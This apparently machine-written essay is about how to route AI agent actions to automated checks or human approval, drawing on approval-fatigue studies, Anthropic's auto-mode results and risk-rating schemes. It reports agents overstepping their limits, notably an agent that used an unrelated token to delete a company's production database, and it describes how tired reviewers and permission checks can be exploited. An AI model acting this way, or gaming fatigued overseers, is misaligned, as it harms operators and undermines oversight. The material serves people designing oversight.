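When a rule sends a harmless action to a person, the company pays for a review it did not need. Over-protection can also be less safe than it looks, because someone who has just approved 40 harmless requests may read the next one less carefully and let a dangerous action through. If the requests are annoying enough, the person may switch them off.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" to describe people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both described it as a core vulnerability when responding to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued for sending reviewers only the higher-impact or uncertain actions.

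### The Claude Code study

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before running most commands or changing files. In "auto mode", a language model checks the proposed actions instead, letting most through and blocking those it classifies as risky. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans and published the studies behind the decision.

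For the main study, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures imply this breakdown:

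| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most requests are probably safe and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is better evidence of how much attention they pay. Some may simply prefer another approach, but they must at least have read the plan.

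By June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had also written a rule that let shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. An organisation whose policy requires human approval may therefore get little more than a log entry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the same pattern in 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example asking to run a script without showing its contents.

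Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade them on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The other measured harm:

| Harm score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible and confined to the local workspace | Overwriting a scratch file |
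| 7 | Serious enough to affect production | Deleting rows from a production database |
| 10 | Company-wide and irreversible | Leaking a company's entire source code |

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that scored 7 or more and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was higher with manual approval at every severity level the company tested.

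The harm scale combines severity and reversibility into one rating, but its examples don't show how to score an action when the two point to different ratings, as they do for the refund (B) and the traffic setting (C). The grading model therefore has to weigh severity against reversibility by an unwritten rule. This matters less for comparing two groups of sessions, as long as the model applies the same rule to both. If the organisation used the harm scale as its consequence rating and also rated reversibility separately, it would count reversibility twice. Keeping the user's request on a separate scale is a good idea, since none of the three ratings used here captures whether anyone asked for the action.

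The study's numbers warrant caution for several reasons. Anthropic was assessing its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer responsible for a live database would probably catch more than 13.6%. The researchers planted the dangerous commands, and real mistakes may be less obvious to both people and software. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

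The production comparison is weaker still. It covers only flagged sessions, so 6.3% is not the rate of serious harm in ordinary use. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. If auto mode's blocks made the safety systems more likely to flag a session, the auto mode group would also contain more sessions in which a block had already prevented the harm.

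### Independent evidence of approval fatigue

Other studies support the direction of Anthropic's findings, though none repeats its test. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of seven types of action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one without close review. Even among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, the share was 61%, not reliably different from the 67% among the rest.

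Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problem. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

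In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used records of behaviour instead. They analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in the later ones, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, and the agents may have improved, in which case some of the extra approvals were correct.

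Tired or inattentive reviewers may not realize that they are missing problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with an agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the visible tests, and the participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers may therefore sincerely but wrongly tell a manager that they are still checking properly.

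### How one request weakens another

Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests of the day and 5% after that, a simplified version of Anthropic's result. If a rule sends 50 requests, each dangerous action among them has a 17% chance of being caught. If it sends 200, with the dangerous ones spread evenly, the average chance is

(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%.

If every profile were equally common, switching from the sum rule to the max rule would produce roughly this increase, from 50 to 200. The max rule would then catch more dangerous actions in total only if it sent the reviewer more than twice as many dangerous actions as the sum rule does. That is impossible if the sum rule already sends the reviewer half of all dangerous actions.

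The same figures give the cost of a needless request. If the catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 requests, each request lowers it by 0.24 percentage points for later requests. Suppose the later requests include ten customer messages like case G, with a combined expected loss of $1,000. Asking about one more $20 refund then costs $2 for the review and adds an expected $2.40 in missed errors, all to guard against an expected loss of 1 cent. The break-even rule for review should count both costs.

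*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this effect with 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A model scores each action's risk, and actions above a threshold go to a reviewer. The reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional request, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is sent |
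|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action for review is worse in all three cases, but the simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, so it isn't evidence that they do. It is more useful for showing how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer. In a version where the reviewer tires after 25 requests, an attacker hides one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeds 40% of the time if the system sends 88% of routine actions for review, and never if it sends 26%. With enough harmless actions, the attack also succeeds against the system that sends 26%.

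The best evidence against dilution, the idea that people review each request less carefully when they get more of them, is a preregistered experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. For a second group, a model let eight legitimate actions through and left the other ten for the person to review, including all seven that overreached. The second group should have blocked more overreach if fewer requests made people more careful, but it blocked 53.9%, compared with 59.6% in the first group.

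Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so this does not contradict the decline that Anthropic saw after 50. It does suggest that when reviewers see only a dozen requests a day, removing a few would do little to improve their attention. In an organisation like that, over-protection mainly takes up reviewers' time.

### Is human approval the strictest level?

Every rule compared so far is based on the assumption that human approval (level 4) protects more than an automated check (level 3). At the catch rates in Anthropic's test, the automated check protects more. An automated check that catches 89% of errors would reduce the $100 expected loss from the customer message (G) to $11, while a person who catches 13.6% would reduce it only to $86.40. An aggregation rule could therefore rank every action correctly and still give the worst ones the weaker check.

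Making the levels cumulative would restore the order. Level 4 would then mean an automated check followed by a person, who could refuse what the check had allowed but could not overrule its blocks. It would catch at least as many errors as the check alone, but it might not catch many more. In Anthropic's test, the person would have blocked 6 commands in addition to the 937 that auto mode blocked. For G, that improvement is worth 57 cents, less than the $2 the review costs.

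Automated checks have serious gaps too. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checks built into Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The checks approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. The researchers then reran the checks on the same actions, with and without a sentence stating the limits of the request.

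| Check | Out-of-scope actions approved: limits unstated | Limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: limits unstated | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor the tools' output contained the limit that made the action wrong. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but means only their own files, and the agent proposes deleting a colleague's. The check cannot detect that unstated limit. Clearer requests prevented this kind of error more effectively than any reviewer could have. When Yang and colleagues added the limits and had the agents redo the tasks from the start, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

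The two tests measure different errors. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous in themselves, while many in the other test were ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target. A user who knows which files are theirs might catch the second kind if they read the prompt, because they have information the check lacks. Yang and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how often users would catch these errors. The routine deletion in case E carries this risk, because a records manager may notice that the wrong customers are on the list, while a general-purpose check would classify the deletion as normal.

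Anthropic's own results support this. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The company calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. So whether level 3 or level 4 is stronger depends on the kind of error and how attentive the reviewer is. An organisation would have to plant both kinds of error to find out which of its own checks is stronger.

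### Redesigning oversight instead of rationing it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem lies in how companies design the reviewer's job. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise automated systems for long periods lose attention and, over time, the skills they need to judge the work. Simply handing more actions to software could make this worse, because reviewers would get less practice and face only the rare, difficult cases. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

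They want developers and employers to design the reviewer's job around what people can do. Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, or review related actions in a batch instead of one command at a time. Managers could plant known errors and give a reviewer who misses them a break or a different task. The person who approves an action should not benefit from its approval. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of good work during training, their models may learn to write requests that tired people accept.

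Other studies offer some support for these ideas. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to let through destructive commands and three other types of action. The 39% rejection rate for plans also suggests that people engage more when they see a whole piece of work. Based on interviews and a survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action. A reversibility rating could therefore help the reviewer decide, as well as help set the oversight level.

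The evidence for planted errors is more mixed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If that pattern is real, planted errors sharpen attention only briefly, and managers would have to plant them often. But the groups were small, and overall the programmers did no better after a visible failure than before one.

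Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. The distinction is fair, but they argue for a programme without testing it. They acknowledge that users may dislike the added friction and that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

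Mitchell and colleagues disagree with rationing less than it first appears, since they also call expert attention scarce and recommend automated checks for whatever does not need human judgement. It is still unclear how much a better-designed job would raise reviewers' catch rate. Matching auto mode in Anthropic's test would take more than a sixfold increase, but a much smaller one could still change some decisions. The record deletion and the account migration each have an expected loss of $10, so a $2 review is worthwhile if the reviewer catches more than 20% of errors. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session, so a modest improvement might be enough, as long as the redesign does not make each review much more expensive.

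## How should ratings of single actions become a rating for a whole deployment?

Most deployed agents do several things, such as editing files, issuing refunds and writing to customers. Someone has to decide what access the agent gets, how much to spend on safeguards and whether the risk team should examine it. Those decisions require combining the ratings of its individual actions into one rating for the deployment. The best rule for this may differ from the one that combined each action's reversibility, consequence and novelty ratings.

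Suppose an agent has the following workload in one month. Under the expected-loss model, the average loss is 1 cent for a refund like case B and $100 for a customer message like case G.

| Case | Actions per month | Expected loss each | Total expected loss | Level under the sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, file edit | 5,000 | $0.00001 | $0.05 | 1 |
| B, refund | 10,000 | $0.01 | $100 | 2 |
| C, traffic setting | 20 | $0.01 | $0.20 | 2 |
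| G, customer message | 1 | $100 | $100 | 4 |

If the whole deployment takes the level of its riskiest action, the single customer message puts all 15,021 actions at level 4. Approving them at $2 per review costs $30,042, about 150 times the total expected loss of $200.25. If each kind of action has its own level, the company pays for one approval, plus some sampled reviews. The total expected loss can't be used to decide which actions a person should approve, but adding it up shows that the refunds put as much money at risk as the message does.

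### Inheriting the highest tier

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* assigns a system of several agents the highest tier of any agent in it, because orchestration can easily spread the effects of a high-risk agent to a low-risk one.

That is a good reason for caution when agents act on each other's output unchecked, but the result depends on where the organisation draws the system's boundary. *Recursive Governance* has an example inventory of 17 agents at a financial institution, with four in the top tier, six in the middle and seven at the bottom. If the institution treated them as one system, inheritance would move the 13 lower agents to the top tier, including one that only feeds a status dashboard.

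Inheritance can also be too lax. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that individually safe agents may not be safe together. One agent's error can cascade through the others, or agents can reinforce each other's mistakes instead of checking them. The TrustX rubric partly accounts for this by giving an agent that orchestrates a fleet a 3 for its control over other agents, which is enough to put the system in the high tier. But a chain of medium-tier agents is still rated medium, however long it is.

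*Recursive Governance* keeps each agent's own tier and separately records whose output each agent uses. If an agent fails its behavioural test, every agent downstream of it has to stop. In a simulation, the failure of a trading agent stopped six others and left ten running. That rule guarantees this result, so the simulation isn't evidence that real failures stay within the recorded connections. A failure could also spread through a password or database that two agents share but nobody listed as a dependency.

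The tiers also don't account for errors that pass from a minor agent to an important one. A tool for looking up reference data may belong in the bottom tier, but if a trading agent relies on it, a wrong entry can cause a bad trade. The institution could test each agent to the standard of the most critical agent that depends on it. This would still be a max rule, but it would raise an agent's tier only where its errors could do more harm.

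### One level for each kind of action

Amazon Web Services' *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts whole systems into four scopes according to their agency and the human oversight they receive. The lowest scope is for systems that cannot change anything unless a person acts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* objects that a single scope is a poor fit for an agent that can read widely but write in only a few places.

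In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) grants authority for each kind of action rather than for the whole deployment. A summary for the security training company SANS distinguishes reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. Each gets one of five levels of autonomy, from a person doing all the work to an agent that acts alone and is audited afterwards. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails might read every mailbox on its own but need a person's approval for each deletion. If the company moves suspicious emails to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them, the agent can handle routine removals alone.

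Each workflow has a row in a table, which also names the person who answers for the agent and the events that prompt a review of its autonomy. Every grant of autonomy has an expiry date. A new version of the agent's model is one such event, because the agent earned its autonomy under the old version. Another could be the removal of two legitimate emails in a quarter. This trigger uses the number of errors rather than the error rate, so it partly accounts for volume. At one error in 10,000 removals, an agent that removes 1,000 emails a quarter will rarely reach two errors, while one that removes 100,000 will make about ten.

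The five kinds of action are still broad. "Spending" covers both a $20 refund and a $45,000 purchase order, so an organisation also needs limits within each kind. Zeltser's "conditional" level allows for this, since the agent acts alone within set limits and a person handles the exceptions.

### Why volume matters

The 10,000 refunds have the same expected loss as the one customer message, but the profile (4,1,1) doesn't show this. A fuel-leak example from Cox, retold by Krisper, has the same problem. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. The small spills total 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one.

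Under the US military standard MIL-STD-882C, both leaks arguably belong in the top frequency class. The one-ounce leaks count as negligible damage, so they get a medium rating, while the weekly 10-pound leak counts as marginal or critical and gets a high one.

The error arises because the top frequency class has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week get the same grade as one a week. On a scale that kept rising in tenfold steps, the small spills would be almost three steps higher on frequency and just over two steps lower on damage. Adding the two grades would rank the leaks correctly. The agent ratings have a bigger gap, because none of them measures how often an action happens.

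Reviewing each refund by hand still isn't worth the cost, because that cost also grows with volume. Volume matters more for safeguards with a fixed cost. If a filter for duplicate refunds costs $30 a month and stops half the errors, it is worth having because it saves $50 a month. For a company that makes only 100 refunds a month, the same filter would save 50 cents a month.

### Large actions in small steps

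An agent can also carry out one large action in many small pieces. Deleting old customer records (case E) has the profile (4,4,1) because an error would cost $100,000. If there are 10,000 records and the agent deletes them one at a time, each deletion puts only $10 at stake, so its profile is (4,1,1). The sum rule lowers the level from an automated check to sampled review, even though the agent deletes the same records. The max rule still requires approval, but the reviewer receives 10,000 requests.

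Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. If purchase orders above $10,000 need approval, an agent can still spend $45,000 without approval by placing ten orders of $4,500. This can happen without any intent to evade the rule, because software is ordinarily written to work through a list one item at a time. Small actions can also add up very quickly. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A check that counted files instead of commands, and paused the agent after 100, would have saved over 99% of them.

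An organisation can therefore set limits on totals, such as the value of a day's orders. The total has to include every agent that uses the same account, or ten agents could each place a $4,500 order without exceeding the limit.

Some combinations of actions are harmful without being large. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) uses the term "session-level action risks" for actions that look reasonable alone but not after what came before, such as when one agent reads a contact's phone number and a later one copies it into calendar notes. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tracks the most sensitive data an agent has accessed, how far its use of tools has escalated, and whether its actions can be undone. Together these give 60 possible states, and 12 ordered rules assign each state a risk level. The data rating never falls, so once an agent has read a password, the password counts as exposed for the rest of the run. This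 is a max rule applied over time, and it could flag an agent that reads a password and then sends a message. It would not flag the ten purchase orders, because the state does not include a running total.

Another option is to approve the pieces together. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Levels of Autonomy* describes a level at which a person approves a plan or a batch, and the agent then carries out the individual steps. The company could hold refunds and release them in batches of 400. Each batch would have a combined expected loss of $4, so a $2 review would break even if it caught half the errors. But the reviewer would have to catch half the errors in 400 refunds for $2, perhaps by looking only at the total and the largest amounts.

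### Errors that copies share

Adding up expected losses gives the right average even if the errors are linked, but it doesn't show how much the company could lose in a bad month. In the model, each of the month's 10,000 refunds has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error that costs $100. If the errors are independent, the company should expect about one a month, and more than five would be very unlikely. If all the refunds depend on the same faulty step, such as one that misreads the currency, they could all go wrong together and cost $1 million. A 1 in 10,000 chance of that loss also has an expected loss of $100, but it could bankrupt a small company.

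Even a weak link matters at high volume. If each of N losses has a standard deviation of σ, and any two have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

σ × √(N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

For the refunds, σ is about $1. The total has a standard deviation of $100 if ρ is 0, about $1,000 if ρ is 0.01, and about $10,000 if ρ is 1.

Copies of one model can have much stronger correlations than 0.01. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70. The number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth is

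N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which is about 1.4 for ten agents and hardly rises for forty. The ten-agent market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone (70.2%). Across four different model families, the correlation was lower, at 0.40.

Begin and colleagues acknowledge that questions about misconceptions may exaggerate the correlation, and they tested only small and mid-sized open models. Their figures therefore don't show how often refund errors would coincide. Other work also finds that different models make the same mistakes. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models that found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers.

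*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system with 21 portfolio-building agents, warns that a shared base model could turn their apparent diversity into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several base models and adding conventional software that does not depend on a language model. For refunds, that software could enforce a daily cap on the total, which limits the loss however strongly the errors are correlated.

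### The intended task or everything within reach?

All these calculations assume that the organisation knows what its agent will do. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where engineers test changes before customers get them. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026). The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

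The agent took an access token, which works like a password, from a file unrelated to its task. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains. The token also allowed deletions, and Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. Within nine seconds, the agent had deleted the production database and the backups stored with it.

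Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports an outage that lasted more than 30 hours. Customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and its founder, Crane, confirmed the following Monday that the lost data had been recovered.

If PocketOS had rated the intended task, the profile would have been close to (1,1,1), which requires only a log entry. If it had rated everything the agent could reach and applied the highest level to the whole deployment, a person would have had to approve every small edit in the test environment and might well have been too tired to catch the deletion.

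It makes more sense to use the rating of the intended tasks to plan where reviewers' time will go, and the rating of the agent's reach to decide what access to remove before it starts. Suppose one task in 10,000 ends in a $100,000 deletion. That adds $10 to the expected loss per task, a million times the expected loss from a file edit, and removing the token that allows the deletion would eliminate it. But someone has to find the token first, and the tool score in *Recursive Governance* would have missed one left in an unrelated file because it counts only the tools in an agent's declared toolset.

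Crane says that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious.

A separate level for deletions would also have sent this one to a person, but only if software had enforced it. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, which did not stop it. The agent also sent the deletion through a general web-request command, so a check based on the tool's name could have treated it as routine.

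Even the reversibility grade depended on how the agent made the deletion. Deletions made through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while those made through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface. Railway also kept separate disaster backups, so the deletion turned out to be a 3 (recovery with outside help) and not a 4. But more than 30 hours afterwards, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. A rater should therefore grade a deletion by the least reversible method available to the agent, and count a backup only after someone has tested restoring from it.

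## Can a mixed rule do better, and how could it be tested?

An organisation can combine rules by letting the total of the ratings decide most cases and setting a minimum oversight level, or floor, for the worst ones. A floor makes most sense for serious harm that nobody can undo, because such harm can ruin a company even if it is unlikely. One simple mixed rule keeps the sum rule's cut-offs but requires human approval whenever reversibility is 4 and consequence is at least 3.

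| Case | Action | Profile | Total | Sum rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Edit a version-controlled file | (1,1,1) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Send a $20 refund | (4,1,1) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| C | Change a production traffic setting | (1,4,1) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| D | Try a new tool in a sandbox | (1,1,4) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| E | Delete the only copy of old records | (4,4,1) | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| F | Move customer accounts to a new system | (3,3,3) | 9 | 3 | 3 |
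| G | Message a customer list with an unfamiliar tool | (4,2,4) | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Only the deletion (E) changes oversight level. The floor covers eight profiles, but five already total 10 or more and so already require human approval. The other three, (4,3,1), (4,3,2) and (4,4,1), move from an automated check to human approval. The mixed rule sends 13 of the 64 profiles to a person, compared with 10 under the sum rule (or 20 if its top cut-off is 9) and 37 under the max rule.

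The traffic setting (C) and the account migration (F) arguably still get too little oversight. Two more floors would fix that. Requiring at least an automated check when consequence is 4 would raise C and two other profiles, and requiring approval when all three ratings are at least 3 would raise only F. But adding a floor for every awkward case would gradually turn the rule into a list of any-condition rules, which require too many approvals. A designer who adds floors until all seven examples come out right also can't use those examples as evidence that the rule works.

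Expected loss alone does not justify the floor. In the expected-loss model, an action with the profile (4,3,1) loses $1 on average, less than the $4 break-even point for a fairly attentive reviewer. The floor still sends it to a person, while F, with an expected loss of $10, gets an automated check. Risk aversion is the reason to accept this, since an error in the first action permanently costs $10,000.

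### The edge of the floor

Under the sum rule, changing one rating by one grade never moves an action by more than one level, but the floor creates two exceptions. Both (4,2,1) and (3,3,1) get sampled review, but raising one rating by one grade turns either into (4,3,1), which needs human approval. Suppose consequence grade 3 starts at $3,000. A routine, irreversible payment of $2,990 then goes through with at most a later audit, while one of $3,010 has to wait for a person to approve it. Giving (4,2,1) and (3,3,1) an automated check instead would remove both exceptions with little extra work.

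The edge also gives teams a reason to understate their ratings. Of the 13 profiles at level 4, nine would lose their human reviewer if a team lowered one rating by one grade. For the deletion, only lowering the reversibility rating would do this, because a consequence rating of 3 still triggers the floor. An auditor can therefore check whether anyone has restored these records from a backup. If raters set the reversibility rating too low by mistake 10% of the time, the deletion also loses its reviewer 10% of the time, compared with 1% under the max rule.

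The team that runs the agent should probably not set the floor, because it bears the delays but often not the harm. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee) describes a framework from Singapore's government technology agency that similarly requires teams to adopt its "cardinal" controls as written, though they may adapt its standard ones. Cardinal controls closely resemble a floor because they attach to particular risks instead of to a profile of ratings.

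Companies that develop advanced AI face the same question on a much larger scale. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) call the choice of acceptable risk levels a political question that governments have so far left to those companies. They suggest surveying the people affected as one way to start answering it. In the record deletion case, those people include the customers whose records would be deleted, who have no say if only the agent's owner sets the floor.

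### Sorting with vetoes

Decision analysts have combined majority support with vetoes for decades. One example is ELECTRE TRI, a method for sorting cases, such as loan applications, into ordered categories. *A user-oriented implementation of the ELECTRE-TRI method integrating preference elicitation support* (Mousseau, Slowinski and Zielniewicz, 2000) explains that each boundary between categories has its own profile. A case gets into the better category if it is "at least as good as" that profile, meaning that the claim has enough weighted support from the criteria and no criterion opposes it too strongly. The required share of support, between 50% and 100%, is called the cutting level.

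For agents, the boundary profiles could be (1,1,1) for level 1, (2,2,2) for level 2 and (3,3,3) for level 3. An action gets the lightest level whose boundary it passes, or level 4 if it passes none. Suppose consequence has 40% of the weight, the other two ratings have 30% each, and the cutting level is 60%. Consequence vetoes a level if it is at least two grades worse than the boundary, and the other ratings do so if they are three grades worse. The traffic setting, with the profile (1,4,1), then goes through these comparisons:

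| Boundary | Ratings at least as good | Their weight | Consequence is worse by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: (1,1,1) | Reversibility, novelty | 60% | 3 grades | Vetoed |
| Level 2: (2,2,2) | Reversibility, novelty | 60% | 2 grades | Vetoed |
| Level 3: (3,3,3) | Reversibility, novelty | 60% | 1 grade | Passed |

The action gets an automated check. Without the vetoes, its two good ratings would have been enough for level 1. This version improves on the mixed rule for C and assigns the other six cases the same levels.

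This is a simplified version, with vetoes that either apply fully or not at all. In the full method, opposition grows gradually between two thresholds. It has an effect only when it exceeds the overall support, as *A theoretical look at ELECTRE TRI-nB and related sorting models* (2020) explains. If the support is s and one criterion's opposition d is larger, the support shrinks to

s × (1 − d) / (1 − s).

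With support of 0.6 and opposition of 0.8, the result is 0.3, and the action fails a cutting level of 0.6.

The max rule is a special case of this method. If the cutting level is 100%, every rating has to be at least as good as the boundary, so the worst rating sets the oversight level. A lower cutting level allows some ratings to fall short of the boundary, within the limits set by the vetoes.

The vetoes do not reproduce the mixed rule's floor, though. Each veto depends on a single rating, so a veto on reversibility alone gives the same result for the refund and the deletion. The deletion reaches level 4 because two of its ratings miss the level 3 boundary. With these settings, any action with two 4s needs approval, including (4,1,4), which could do only trivial harm.

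ELECTRE TRI also has many settings, and few managers could say whether the weight on consequence should be 40% or 45%. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, argues that asking people for such values invites arbitrary answers, partly because the same weight means different things in different models. It is better to ask them to classify concrete cases. Mousseau and colleagues' software infers the weights and the cutting level from such examples and flags any it cannot reconcile. Tests of the procedure suggest that twice as many examples as criteria are enough if the other settings are fixed. Six examples would then be enough for three ratings, and a manager could provide them in one meeting.

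### A table instead of a formula

If people find it easier to judge cases than weights, an organisation could let them judge every case. There are only 64 profiles, so a group could agree on an oversight level for each.

Software security has moved in this direction. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) sets out version 2 of the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which helps organisations decide how urgently to deal with a software flaw. Spring and colleagues object to turning qualitative judgements into numbers without justification, writing that "decisions are not numbers". SSVC uses decision trees instead. An analyst answers a few questions about the flaw, such as whether attackers are already using it, and the answers lead to a decision.

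Each tree can also be written as a table with one row for every combination of answers. Teams share the definitions of the answers, but each team chooses the decision in each row according to its appetite for risk. Spring and colleagues found that the table format makes disagreements easy to locate, because someone can say "I'm unsure about row 16".

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its own version, the CISA (2022) guide, with 36 rows and four decisions. "Act", the most urgent, appears in four rows, all for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The guide uses a max rule for one input, grading harm to essential services and harm to public well-being separately and then taking the higher grade. Irreversible harm to well-being, such as multiple deaths, always makes this input "high". But the decision is still "Track", the least urgent of the four,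 if nobody has published a way to exploit the flaw, attackers can't automate an attack, and an attack would give only partial control.

No scoring formula that adds points for each answer could reproduce CISA's table. Suppose one flaw gives attackers total control but can't be exploited automatically, while another can be exploited automatically but gives only partial control. If no exploit is known and the potential harm is high, the automatable flaw is more urgent ("Attend" against "Track*"). If a public demonstration exists and the harm is medium, the flaw that gives total control is more urgent ("Track*" against "Track"). A formula that adds points would have to rank the same flaw higher both times, because in each case the two flaws get the same points for exploit status and harm.

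The reversal may reflect a real interaction between the ratings or a mistake, and the table alone does not show which. A group that fills in a table for its agents should look for such reversals and write down a reason for each one it keeps. It should also check that raising a rating never lowers the oversight level, because a table, unlike a sum with positive weights, does not guarantee this.

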